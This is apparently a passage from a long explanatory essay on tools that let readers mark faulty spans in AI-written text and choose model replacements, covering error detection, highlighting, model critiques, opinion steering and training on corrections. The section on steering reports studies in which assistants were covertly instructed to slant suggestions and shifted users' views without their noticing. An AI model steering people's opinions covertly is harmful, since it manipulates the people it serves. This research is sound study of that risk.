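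When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably raised the 80% above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

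Classifying a mammogram is quite different from reading a draft. Fluent, confident prose might strengthen the bias, but the review calls this plausible, not established, because none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

Carelessness is part of the explanation, but checking also rarely finds an error. Suppose that one sentence in 200 is wrong and that checking a sentence against the source takes 10 seconds. A person then spends about 33 minutes checking per error, and someone who skims will be right to accept nearly every sentence. Better models make checking even less rewarding. Suppose a new model makes 5 errors where the old one made 10, but readers relax and their detection rate drops from 0.6 to 0.2. With the same f and g as before, 4.15 errors remain, compared with 4.9 for the old model, so halving the errors in the draft improves the finished text only slightly.

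Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that teaching people a model's failure patterns helped them predict when it was likely to fail but didn't make the person and the model more accurate together. This is less surprising given the distinction that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) draws, in its survey of experiments, between skepticism, verification and reliance. A reader can doubt a figure without looking it up, or look it up and still accept what the model wrote.

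Visible contradictions seem to help people find errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations were inconsistent. The two sentences of the barrier summary are both wrong but agree with each other, so readers get no such warning. Infilling could even make errors harder to find, because a model that favours replacements that fit the surrounding text will tend to remove contradictions.

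### Faults with no words to mark

Some of the worst faults are omissions. Suppose the report on the barrier warns that the work will close the town's only bridge for six months, and the summary doesn't mention it. A reader who checks every sentence of the summary against the report will find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, the reader has to check whether each important point in the report appears in the summary, which takes much longer and mostly defeats the purpose of having a summary.

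Omissions are hard to notice, but a reader who notices one can easily work around it by selecting a neighbouring sentence and asking the tool to add the missing point.

Misleading selection of material is even harder to find. A summary might quote three residents who welcome the barrier and none of the forty who objected. Each quotation is accurate, so there is no false sentence to mark, and readers might disagree about whether the summary is unfair. Correcting it could require changing the balance of the whole text, which is better done by full regeneration or by a person.

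AI-drafted replies to patients show that omissions are a practical problem. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient-portal messages, which found that the drafts often skipped follow-up questions. A doctor reading such a draft sees a polite and possibly accurate answer, and has to think of the missing question. The study also found the drafts too long and sometimes inaccurate. Errors and extraneous details also lead to extra editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), but a doctor can at least see those and cross them out.

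Omissions can lower the overall detection rate a lot. If 3 of the 10 errors in the earlier example are omissions, and the reader misses all 3 but still catches 60% of the other 7, d falls to 0.42 and 6.4 errors remain.

### Highlighting doubtful words

If people miss errors, software could point to the places where errors are likely. The other 18 translators in the trial by Sarti and colleagues worked with highlighted words, using one of three methods:

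- Human highlights marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.
- A trained detector marked words that looked wrong to a model trained on errors that people had labelled.
- An uncertainty method ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off, and marked words whose probability varied a lot between runs.

The table shows what happened to the planted errors. The last two columns give the number of major errors of any kind that professional annotators found in a sample of the edited text, averaged over three translators. Before editing, the sample had 55 such errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

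| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Human | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors, a worthwhile gain when the errors are this serious. But they still left 40% of the planted errors in the text when the uncertainty method had highlighted all of them, so highlighting an error is not enough to get it corrected.

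The uncertainty method's perfect score probably also overstates how well it would find a model's own errors. The researchers wrote the planted errors themselves, so the translation model was likely to assign those words a low probability. It would probably assign a higher probability to its own mistakes, since it had chosen those words as likely.

The last two columns are less encouraging. In Italian, translators with either kind of automatic highlight left more major errors than those with no highlights. In Dutch, translators with highlights from the uncertainty method did best, and those with human highlights did worst. With only three translators in each group, one careless or unusually strict person could have caused these differences. The trial is decent evidence that highlights help with glaring errors, but it doesn't show that they improve the text as a whole.

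False alarms were common. Translators changed only 20% to 28% of the characters that the two automatic methods highlighted, although these figures understate the methods' accuracy, because correcting the ending of a highlighted word leaves its other letters unchanged. Several translators called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Most said that the highlights didn't help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for planted errors suggest that they did. None of the methods made people consistently faster.

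Translators who saw highlights edited the unhighlighted text less than those who didn't in Dutch, but more in Italian. In the Dutch social media posts, translators using the trained detector changed 8% of the unhighlighted characters, while translators without highlights changed 17% of the same characters. In Italian, the figures were 18% with highlights and 6% without, so the highlights seem to have made people edit more throughout the text.

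One planted error, an added passage, fits the idea that highlights lead translators to neglect unmarked text. Everyone working without highlights corrected it, but the trained detector failed to mark it, and half of the translators using the detector left it in. Some translators, however, said that errors missed by the highlights led them to ignore the marks and check every sentence. That is sensible, but it means the highlights no longer help them.

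### Highlights in code

Programmers face a similar problem when they check a model's code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer saw one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed.

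The low-probability highlights didn't help. People passed 30% of the tests with them and 38% with no highlights, and took slightly longer. With highlights based on earlier edits, they passed 50% and finished sooner, averaging 8.6 minutes instead of 9.3. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and the 10-minute limit cut many people off before they finished.

Low probability is a poor sign of error because it often means only that there were several good ways to continue. In the barrier summary, "thirty months", "30 months" and "two and a half years" would share the probability, so a tool might highlight the right answer. A wrong name with only one usual spelling could go unhighlighted. The programmers found highlights on ordinary, correct code, and one said there were so many that "I completely ignored it".

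The highlights based on earlier edits were better, but they relied on six people's corrections of the same code, which no tool would have for a new text. The result suggests that good highlights would be useful, but it doesn't show how to produce them.

The evidence that people neglect unhighlighted text is again weak. With these better highlights, people kept 87% of the unhighlighted tokens, compared with 79% of all tokens when nothing was highlighted, partly because the highlights had already picked out many of the faulty tokens. One program gives a cleaner test because its only highlight marked one fault, while an unusual case elsewhere also needed attention. Three of the nine people who saw the highlight overlooked the unusual case, compared with two of the eleven who saw no highlights. This is no real difference, although those three submitted their work sooner.

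Highlighting can also mislead readers when it marks support for an answer instead of doubt. The method in *HoT* (2025) highlights the facts from a question that the model has used in its answer. With these highlights, people checked answers in 47 seconds on average, about 15 seconds faster than without them. They recognised 84% of right answers as right but only 55% of wrong answers as wrong, barely better than guessing. The researchers found that the highlights tended to make people believe the answer was right. A tool that coloured the well-supported parts of a summary might therefore make its readers less careful.

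### Critiques written by a model

A written critique can explain what is wrong, which a highlight doesn't do. For the barrier summary, a critique might point out that the report gives thirty months, not eighteen. The reader can check that in seconds, which is much easier than searching the summary for an unknown fault. A critique can also point out that something is missing.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to write critiques of computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Programmers then rated several critiques of the same code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind that the programmers rated highly.

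CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than programmers did on their own, though the programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT's help were more complete than those they wrote alone. They also contained more false alarms, such as invented bugs and trivial complaints, but fewer than the critiques CriticGPT wrote by itself.

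The researchers could adjust this trade-off. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

The predicted rating comes from a model trained on the human ratings. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more made-up ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best. For a correction tool, the best setting would depend on the text, since a reader would put up with more false alarms in a contract than in an invitation.

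The researchers gave people the model's comments as a starting point for their own review. People often kept or deleted comments but less often added new ones. Their critiques were no more complete than the model's, so they seem to have mainly filtered the model's comments. Suppose a critic finds 70% of the errors and a reader working alone finds 60%. If the two search independently, together they miss only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. If the reader only sorts through the critic's comments, they miss at least 30%. Reading the draft before the critique would probably help keep the two searches independent.

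OpenAI also tried the trained critic, without the step that picks among 28 candidates, on general ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". Where the critic found a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had found something, but the result does show that a critique can help people find faults in text that someone has already approved.

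CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, and current models should be much better at finding errors. But people might still filter the critic's findings instead of looking for errors themselves. If anything, they have less reason to look when the critic is usually right.

### InkSync's warnings and audit

Replacements can introduce errors too, which is the last term of the formula. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, designed an editor called InkSync around this problem. Its model, GPT-4, proposes changes inside the document, and the person accepts or dismisses each one. Three features deal with false information:

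1. Warn. The model labels each proposed edit according to whether it adds information that wasn't in the document. If it does, the person sees a warning that the edit contains new, unverified information.
2. Verify. The person can ask for help with checking. InkSync then suggests web searches, which open in a browser, and the person can label the edit as verified, incorrect or not sure.
3. Audit. InkSync keeps a record of the text that came from the model. A later reader, who may be someone else, sees that text highlighted in the finished document and can check it in the same way.

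The design assumes that a model may be able to identify a claim as new even when it can't determine whether the claim is true. The researchers checked 200 edits by hand and agreed with the model's label on 97.5% of them.

They tested these features with 35 people, mostly US office workers, who had five minutes to adapt a travel agency's email to a particular customer. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected to be unfamiliar. To ensure there were errors to find, the software prompted GPT-4 to insert subtle factual errors on every other request, so each person received about three false suggestions per email.

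| Support | False edits kept out or flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Warnings and suggested searches | 43.5% |
| Warnings, searches and a later audit | 73% |

Without support, people accepted more than three-quarters of the false suggestions, even though about half of the tool's suggestions were false. Warnings and searches nearly doubled the share of false suggestions that people rejected. An audit then caught roughly half of the remaining false edits. This supports having a second reader, especially one who can see which parts the machine wrote.

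To achieve this gain, people spent nearly a third of the five minutes on checks, making about two per email at 44 seconds each. Some of the gain may have come from people growing more suspicious, if they did the task without support first. Auditors only flagged errors, so someone still had to correct them.

InkSync's warnings would make little difference to the example at the start of this section. If 6% of replacements contain a false new claim and people accept 77% of those, g is about 0.046. With warnings and searches, people accept about 57%, and g falls to 0.034. Over six replacements, that prevents less than a tenth of an error, and the four errors nobody marked remain.

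The idea could be more useful if a tool applied it to the original draft, warning about claims that don't appear in the source. Warning about all new text would be useless when a model has written the entire summary, because every sentence would be marked. In the barrier summary, the tool would flag "eighteen months" if the checking model read the report correctly.

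## Do the offered replacements steer the writer?

Once a reader has marked a fault, the model writes the options. Suppose that the barrier summary also includes the sentence "Residents will be delighted at how soon it is all over", and the reader marks it because the cheerfulness is out of place. The tool offers three replacements:

- "Residents will welcome the end of the work."
- "Residents look forward to having the barrier."
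- "Residents are pleased that the barrier is on its way."

All three replacements are calmer, and the reader can choose any of them. But if 40 of the 43 residents quoted in the report objected to the barrier, all three mislead in the same way, so any choice would correct the tone but leave the passage slanted.

A tool can steer writers in at least three ways. First, they can pick only from the sentences it offers. Second, the first fluent option can have an anchoring effect, so that writers ask whether it is acceptable instead of working out what to say. Third, each accepted option shifts the text slightly, and these shifts add up.

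Writers may find it hard to notice a bias accumulating across the replacements they accept. Suppose that a writer working alone would choose favourable and unfavourable wording equally often, but that 60% of the replacements the writer accepts from a tool are favourable. After n replacements, the expected surplus of favourable over unfavourable ones is 0.6n − 0.4n = 0.2n. The standard deviation, which measures the typical variation due to chance, is √(4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × n), or about 0.98√n.

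| Replacements | Expected surplus | Chance scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one document) | 4 | 4.4 |
| 200 (ten documents) | 40 | 14 |
| 20,000 (a thousand documents) | 4,000 | 139 |

In a single document, the slant in the offered replacements is smaller than the random variation, so even a writer who kept count would not notice it. It becomes unmistakable only over many documents, such as a thousand. A writer's feeling of not having been influenced is therefore poor evidence that the replacements had no effect.

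### Experiments on opinion

Most of the evidence comes from autocomplete tools, which suggest how to continue a text as the person types. None of the opinion experiments in this part tested replacements for a marked span.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third, the control group, wrote without help. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested more text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

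Compared with the control group, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Their own views moved less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the favourable assistant's users said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The difference between group averages was about 0.5 standard deviations for the text and 0.2 for the survey, which researchers usually call medium and small effects.

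Haste explains only part of this. Text written in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but text written in four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20. Only 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant, and 10% of those who agreed with it, considered its suggestions unbalanced.

The researchers didn't measure anyone's views beforehand. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, did. In the first of its two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the assisted group's views ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's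 position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so new arguments can't fully explain the shift.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assisted people who accepted no suggestions. They were not a random sample, but in the earlier experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, comparing those who accepted nothing with the whole control group would understate the effect.

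The second experiment recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group didn't move. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). About three-quarters of people with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The study measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

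Warnings have worked in other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong advice on one kind of sample, and then classified more without it. Warnings reduced the errors they carried over into the unaided task. Perhaps a warned person can look harder at a tissue sample, whereas an essay on the death penalty has no correct answer to check against. The warning may also need to be specific. InkSync's warnings, which helped people reject false claims, were each attached to a particular edit.

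### How suggestions change what people write about

To find out how the influence works, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) had 19 people write with a biased assistant, then watch a replay of their session with an interviewer. Many described anchoring. One, a trained writer, said of the moment a suggestion appeared, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

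The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant raised. Some rejected a suggestion but then argued against it, so they still wrote about the topic it had introduced.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with others around the world. If someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. The odds were still 1.65 times as high for the topic appearing in the words people typed themselves.

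These odds overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continues what the writer has begun, so someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

There is less evidence that influence builds up within a single text. Two interviewees said they came to trust the assistant and stopped reading its suggestions in full. But Jakesch and colleagues found that the slant was present from the first sentence and stayed about the same to the end.

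### Would marked spans have the same effect?

Replacing a marked span probably steers a writer's opinions less than autocomplete does. Autocomplete interrupts people while they are still deciding what to say, but someone who marks a span asks for help only after reading the passage and objecting to it. The replacement is also usually short, and the surrounding text limits its content.

However, people often ask for a replacement because they can't find the words, which may make them more willing to accept what they get. If the model also wrote the draft, it had already chosen the topics before anyone marked a passage. The experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased. Ordinary assistants presumably influence writers less, and not always in the same direction.

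*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on editing. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revised draft. Three models revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. The researchers compared meanings using software that turns each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

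One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion. A person might well approve that edit at a glance.

The test used small, cheap models that rewrote the text without anyone marking a span, and no writer reviewed the results. A tool that regenerates only a marked span would protect the rest of the essay, but the model could still change the meaning inside the span.

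The same paper reports a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by heavy chatbot users were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position. This evidence is weaker because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

### Style and sameness

Models can also make different people's writing more alike, without anyone intending it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Randomly chosen participants in each group had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour any culture.

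Indians who used the tool wrote more like Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, compared with 19% for Americans, but each accepted suggestion sped up their writing less. People in both countries accepted more suggestions as they went on, from 9.2% in the first third of a task to 15.9% in the last. They may have become less critical, or the suggestions may simply have improved as the model had more text to work from.

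The second explanation is encouraging for span replacement. In the researchers' early checks, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context. When replacing a span, the model has a prefix and usually a suffix as context, so it should fall back on Western defaults less often, at least in a text that is already distinctive.

People can edit a machine's style out of a text, but only partly. In Baumler, Bao and colleagues' *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 81 people worked on personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some alone and post-edited machine drafts of others. The researchers compared the texts using a model trained to recognise authors by their style. These are the effect sizes, in standard deviations:

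| Finding | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Editing brought the draft closer to the person's own style | 0.55 |
| Editing moved the draft away from the machine's style | 0.41 |
| The edited text was still closer to the machine's style than to the person's | 1.43 |
| Different people's edited texts were more alike than their unaided texts | 1.42 |

Despite this gap, the participants rated the edited texts as just as true to their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. The measurements may exaggerate the gap, because each person's unaided texts were for different tasks than the edited ones. An apology and wedding vows by the same person would differ somewhat anyway.

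These people typed their corrections themselves. With a span tool, the model would write the corrections too, so the finished text would probably keep more of the machine's style.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found a similar limit in work by specialists. They analysed 869 sessions in which people with an incentive to satisfy expert reviewers edited either the published abstract of a computer science paper or a machine-written version. Before editing, the machine-written abstracts had better-built sentences and made it clearer who did what, but the human ones connected their ideas better. These differences remained after editing.

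The editors were trying to get an abstract accepted, not to make it sound human, so this gap isn't necessarily a fault. But it suggests that people tend to work within the draft they receive. When editors with at least a master's degree learned that a machine had written the abstract, substitutions rose by 18.8 percentage points as a share of their edits, and broader restructuring fell by 16.1 points. A span tool makes local edits even easier, but they can't do much for a text whose ideas don't connect.

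In the same study, substitution, which is what span tools do, improved weak passages more than adding, cutting or restructuring did. Editing tended to make the strongest passages worse. Some of this pattern is probably chance, because unusually low or high scores tend to move toward the average after any change.

### Influence or help?

Much of this influence could simply be help. The writer judges which passage to mark and can reject every option with a click. In the 2023 experiment, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting anything, and those who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. Writers may also want standard phrasing. A contract clause doesn't need a personal style, and a scientist writing in a second language may be glad to sound like everyone else. Even a change of opinion isn't always a problem, since a suggestion can remind people of a point they consider important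 once they see it.

These are good reasons not to count every accepted suggestion as influence. Still, having to click to accept a suggestion protects writers less than it seems. They can reject what they disagree with, but a slanted selection of true statements gives them little to disagree with. As the accounts of people who felt in control show, being free to reject an option can also make people more relaxed about accepting it.

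A better test would compare the replacements people choose with what the same people write unaided. For a random half of the marked spans, the tool would ask the writer to type a replacement before showing any options. If the chosen replacements were clearer than the typed ones but made the same points, the tool would be helping. If the chosen replacements made different points, the tool might be steering the writer, although the writer might also have found a better point.

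Using two models with opposite slants would help to separate these cases. Let s(A) and s(B) be the average position of the finished texts with each model. Then

steering = s(A) − s(B)

If two models write equally well and only help people say what they mean, the difference between texts written with each should be about zero. In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, the two assistants each moved the text about 0.29 from the control group in opposite directions, a difference of roughly 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nobody knows how large the difference would be for marked spans, but a trial would be fairly easy to run.

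Researchers could also show writers both versions of a passage a week later, without saying which was which, and ask which they preferred. That wouldn't be enough on its own, because writers would also prefer an option that had changed their minds. Readers could provide another check. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a systematic difference, caused by AI use, in how readers see writers and their opinions. If readers guessed a writer's position from the finished text and the writer said they were wrong, the tool would have failed at something the writer cared about.

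### Designs that might steer less

The simplest change is to offer options that differ in content. For the sentence about residents, the tool could offer "Most of the residents quoted in the report object to the barrier", "Three residents welcome the barrier and forty object", and a version that leaves out residents' views. The differences make it obvious that the writer has a choice. Bhat and colleagues recommend alternatives for this reason, and suggest showing how each would change the surrounding text. Offering varied options suits questions of emphasis and tone better than questions of fact, where some options would be false, and in both cases the model still determines which options the writer sees.

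Asking for the writer's intention first deals with anchoring more directly. In *Borrowed or kept?*, the software hid the AI panel from one group until they had written down their position and an outline of three to five points. Naaman voluntarily writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. A span tool could prompt the writer for a short note, such as "say that most residents objected". The note would also serve as the model's instruction, and the writer could check the options against it. A two-word correction doesn't justify a note, so the tool should request one only when the marked passage expresses a judgement, which it would need some way to recognise.

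A more unusual idea is to make suggestions deliberately imperfect. Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, gave 27 creative writers an editor that offered two kinds of GPT-3.5 suggestion. One was a fluent continuation of the story. The other combined four unrelated fragments: a plot turn, a detail of the setting, a harmless background event and a joking line. Writers kept less of the fragments than of the fluent text and rewrote them more. They found the fluent text better for making progress and the fragments better for generating ideas. They sometimes used a suggestion's idea without keeping any of its words.

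Writers rewrote the fragments more partly because the fragments made no sense as they stood. Writers also chose which kind to request, so they may have asked for fragments when they already wanted to experiment. Rewriting protects a person's style better than it protects their choice of subject, since the ideas still come from the model. Like Arnold and Kim's prototypes, which require the user to take part, this approach gives up speed to involve the writer. That could be worthwhile in a short story or a eulogy, but someone correcting a detail such as "eighteen months" would think the tool was broken.

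## Does correcting the text also correct the model?

Correcting the text usually doesn't correct the model. When the reader of the barrier summary replaces "eighteen months" with "thirty months", the model that wrote the summary stays the same. To change the model, someone has to train it on the correction, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text.

| What changes | How it happens | How long it lasts |
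|---|---|---|
| The document | Software swaps in the replacement | As long as the document exists |
| The session | The model reads the corrected text before it writes more | Until the session ends or the text drops out of what the model reads |
| The weights | A developer trains the model on the correction | In every later session with the trained model |

Most tools change only the document by default. The correction also affects the rest of the session if the model later reads the corrected text. Suppose the reader next asks for a press release based on the summary. If the model receives the corrected version, it will probably write "thirty months". If the conversation also contains the first draft, the model could use either figure. A new session the next day contains neither version, and the model could make the original mistake again.

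### Translation systems that learned as people worked

Translators notice this problem quickly because the same names and terms keep coming up. *Correct-and-Memorize* (Weng, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learned from corrections in two ways.

The first was a memory of corrected words. Along with each word, the system stored a numerical record of the context in which the person had corrected it. When a similar context came up, the system could copy the stored word. For each new word w, it combined two sets of probabilities:

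P(w) = (1 − θ) × P(w from the model) + θ × P(w from the memory)

The system computed a new value of θ, a number between 0 and 1, for each word. After each finished sentence, it also adjusted the model's weights slightly to make the corrected translation more probable. In one news story, a person corrected "filmmakers" and the name "redford", and the system got both right in the next sentence.

Three volunteers corrected translations until they were satisfied. When the system learned from their corrections, they made 1.81 corrections and took 51.5 seconds per sentence from Chinese to English, compared with 2.19 corrections and 62.3 seconds when it didn't. From English to Chinese, the time fell from 30.9 to 26.9 seconds with learning, although the BLEU score was slightly lower. Three people are too few to establish the size of the gain, but a gain is plausible. In a simulated test, learning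 from earlier sentences raised the BLEU score of uncorrected translations by 4.1 points. Adjusting the weights alone raised it by 3.6 points, and using the memory alone raised it by 0.6.

The system returned to its original weights at the start of each session, so even a change to the weights didn't have to be permanent. This discarded anything it had learned that would have helped with the next job, but it also kept one person's mistaken correction out of everyone else's translations.

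In *Interactive Text Generation*, Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023) trained a model to make better use of corrections. A program simulated the user. It was given a target sentence from a news summary, and it inserted, deleted or replaced single words to move the model's draft towards that sentence. The model learned to produce the whole target from these hints. For example, if the user added "NASA", the model might add "spacecraft" by itself.

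The program always made six edits. When it made two in each of three rounds, with the model revising the draft between rounds, the result scored about 7 BLEU points higher than when it made all six at once. The model could infer some words from the first edits, which left the later edits for words it couldn't infer. Training had changed the model's weights to teach it how to respond to edits in general, but a new user's correction still affected only the current draft.

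### Saving corrections as written notes

A tool can also carry a correction into later sessions without any training, by saving a note and showing it to the model next time. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tested a system called CIPHER that does this:

1. When a new document arrives, the software finds the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the notes saved with them.
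2. The model merges these notes into one description of what the user likes, and writes its text with that description in the prompt.
3. The user edits the text.
4. If the edit is large, the model writes a new note describing a preference that would explain it. If the edit is small, the software saves the description it has just used, as if the user had confirmed it.

GPT-4 simulated a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points for summaries of Wikipedia pages. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that didn't learn. Three people also edited some of the summaries to match preferences they were given. They left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, compared with 77% when the model was given the preferences directly.

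Notes that are too general can do harm. Two other versions kept one description for all kinds of documents. Their summaries needed 20% and 35% more editing than those of the system that learned nothing, presumably because they applied a preference for one kind of document to all the others.

CIPHER is also better suited to style than to facts. Changing "eighteen" to "thirty" is a tiny edit, so the last step could easily count it as approval. Even if the model did write a note, it might be "prefers thirty months", which would be useless for the next report. "Check durations against the source" would be more useful, but the edit alone doesn't show that the reader cares about this. One advantage of CIPHER is that its notes are in plain language, so the user can read them and fix a bad one, which nobody can do with weights.

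### Turning a correction into a preference pair

Developers often train chatbots on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. Correcting a span also produces such a pair, because the rejected text and its accepted replacement share the same context.

A common way to train on these pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers had usually trained a separate model to predict people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot score well on those predictions. DPO trains the chatbot on the pairs directly. The software keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and measures how far the new model has moved from it towards the preferred text:

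margin = β × {[log π(y₁) − log π(y₂)] − [log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂)]}

loss = −log σ(margin)

Here y₁ is the text with the accepted replacement and y₂ is the text with the rejected words. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. Both models receive the same prompt and source. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

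At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the accepted text more probable relative to the rejected text. The biggest adjustments come from pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

Now apply this to a corrected span. As before, p is the prefix and s is the suffix. Let m₁ be the accepted replacement and m₂ the rejected words. The probability of a text is a product of steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

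log π(y₁) = log π(p) + log π(m₁ | p) + log π(s | p, m₁)

log π(y₂) = log π(p) + log π(m₂ | p) + log π(s | p, m₂)

When we subtract the second line from the first, the prefix cancels:

log π(y₁) − log π(y₂) = [log π(m₁ | p) − log π(m₂ | p)] + [log π(s | p, m₁) − log π(s | p, m₂)]

The first bracket compares the two versions of the span, as a developer would want. The second contains only the suffix. Its words are the same in both texts, but their probabilities don't cancel because they depend on what comes before.

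### Why the suffix can teach the wrong lesson

If the reader of the barrier summary corrects only the duration, y₁ still contains the claim that the barrier will be ready before the winter of 2028, which contradicts the corrected duration of thirty months. DPO nevertheless treats all of y₁, including that claim, as the preferred text.

The table shows the invented probabilities for the frozen copy, followed by two models that training could produce.

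| | Frozen copy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thirty months" after the prefix | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| "eighteen months" after the prefix | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Suffix after "thirty months" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Suffix after "eighteen months" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First bracket | 1.25 | 2.64 | 1.25 |
| Second bracket | −2.30 | −2.30 | −0.92 |
| Sum | −1.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With β = 1, both trained models have a margin of 0.34 − (−1.05) = 1.39 and therefore the same DPO loss, 0.22, but only Model A has learned the correction. Model B writes "eighteen months" as often as before and has become four times as likely to follow "thirty months" with the false date.

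Real training would probably do some of both. The simplest remedy is to mask the suffix, leaving its tokens out of the loss. Only the first bracket then counts, so Model B's margin falls to zero. Another is to build the pair from the finished text, after the person has corrected the closing sentence too. Both versions are then consistent, and the suffix of the accepted version is worth learning.

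An infilling model avoids the problem because it reads the suffix before it writes the middle. The prefix and suffix terms both cancel, leaving the comparison log π(m₁ | p, s) − log π(m₂ | p, s). Training on such pairs should help the model write the correct passage even when the suffix conflicts with it. It is less clear whether this training would also help the model get the duration right in a first draft, since no suffix exists at that point.

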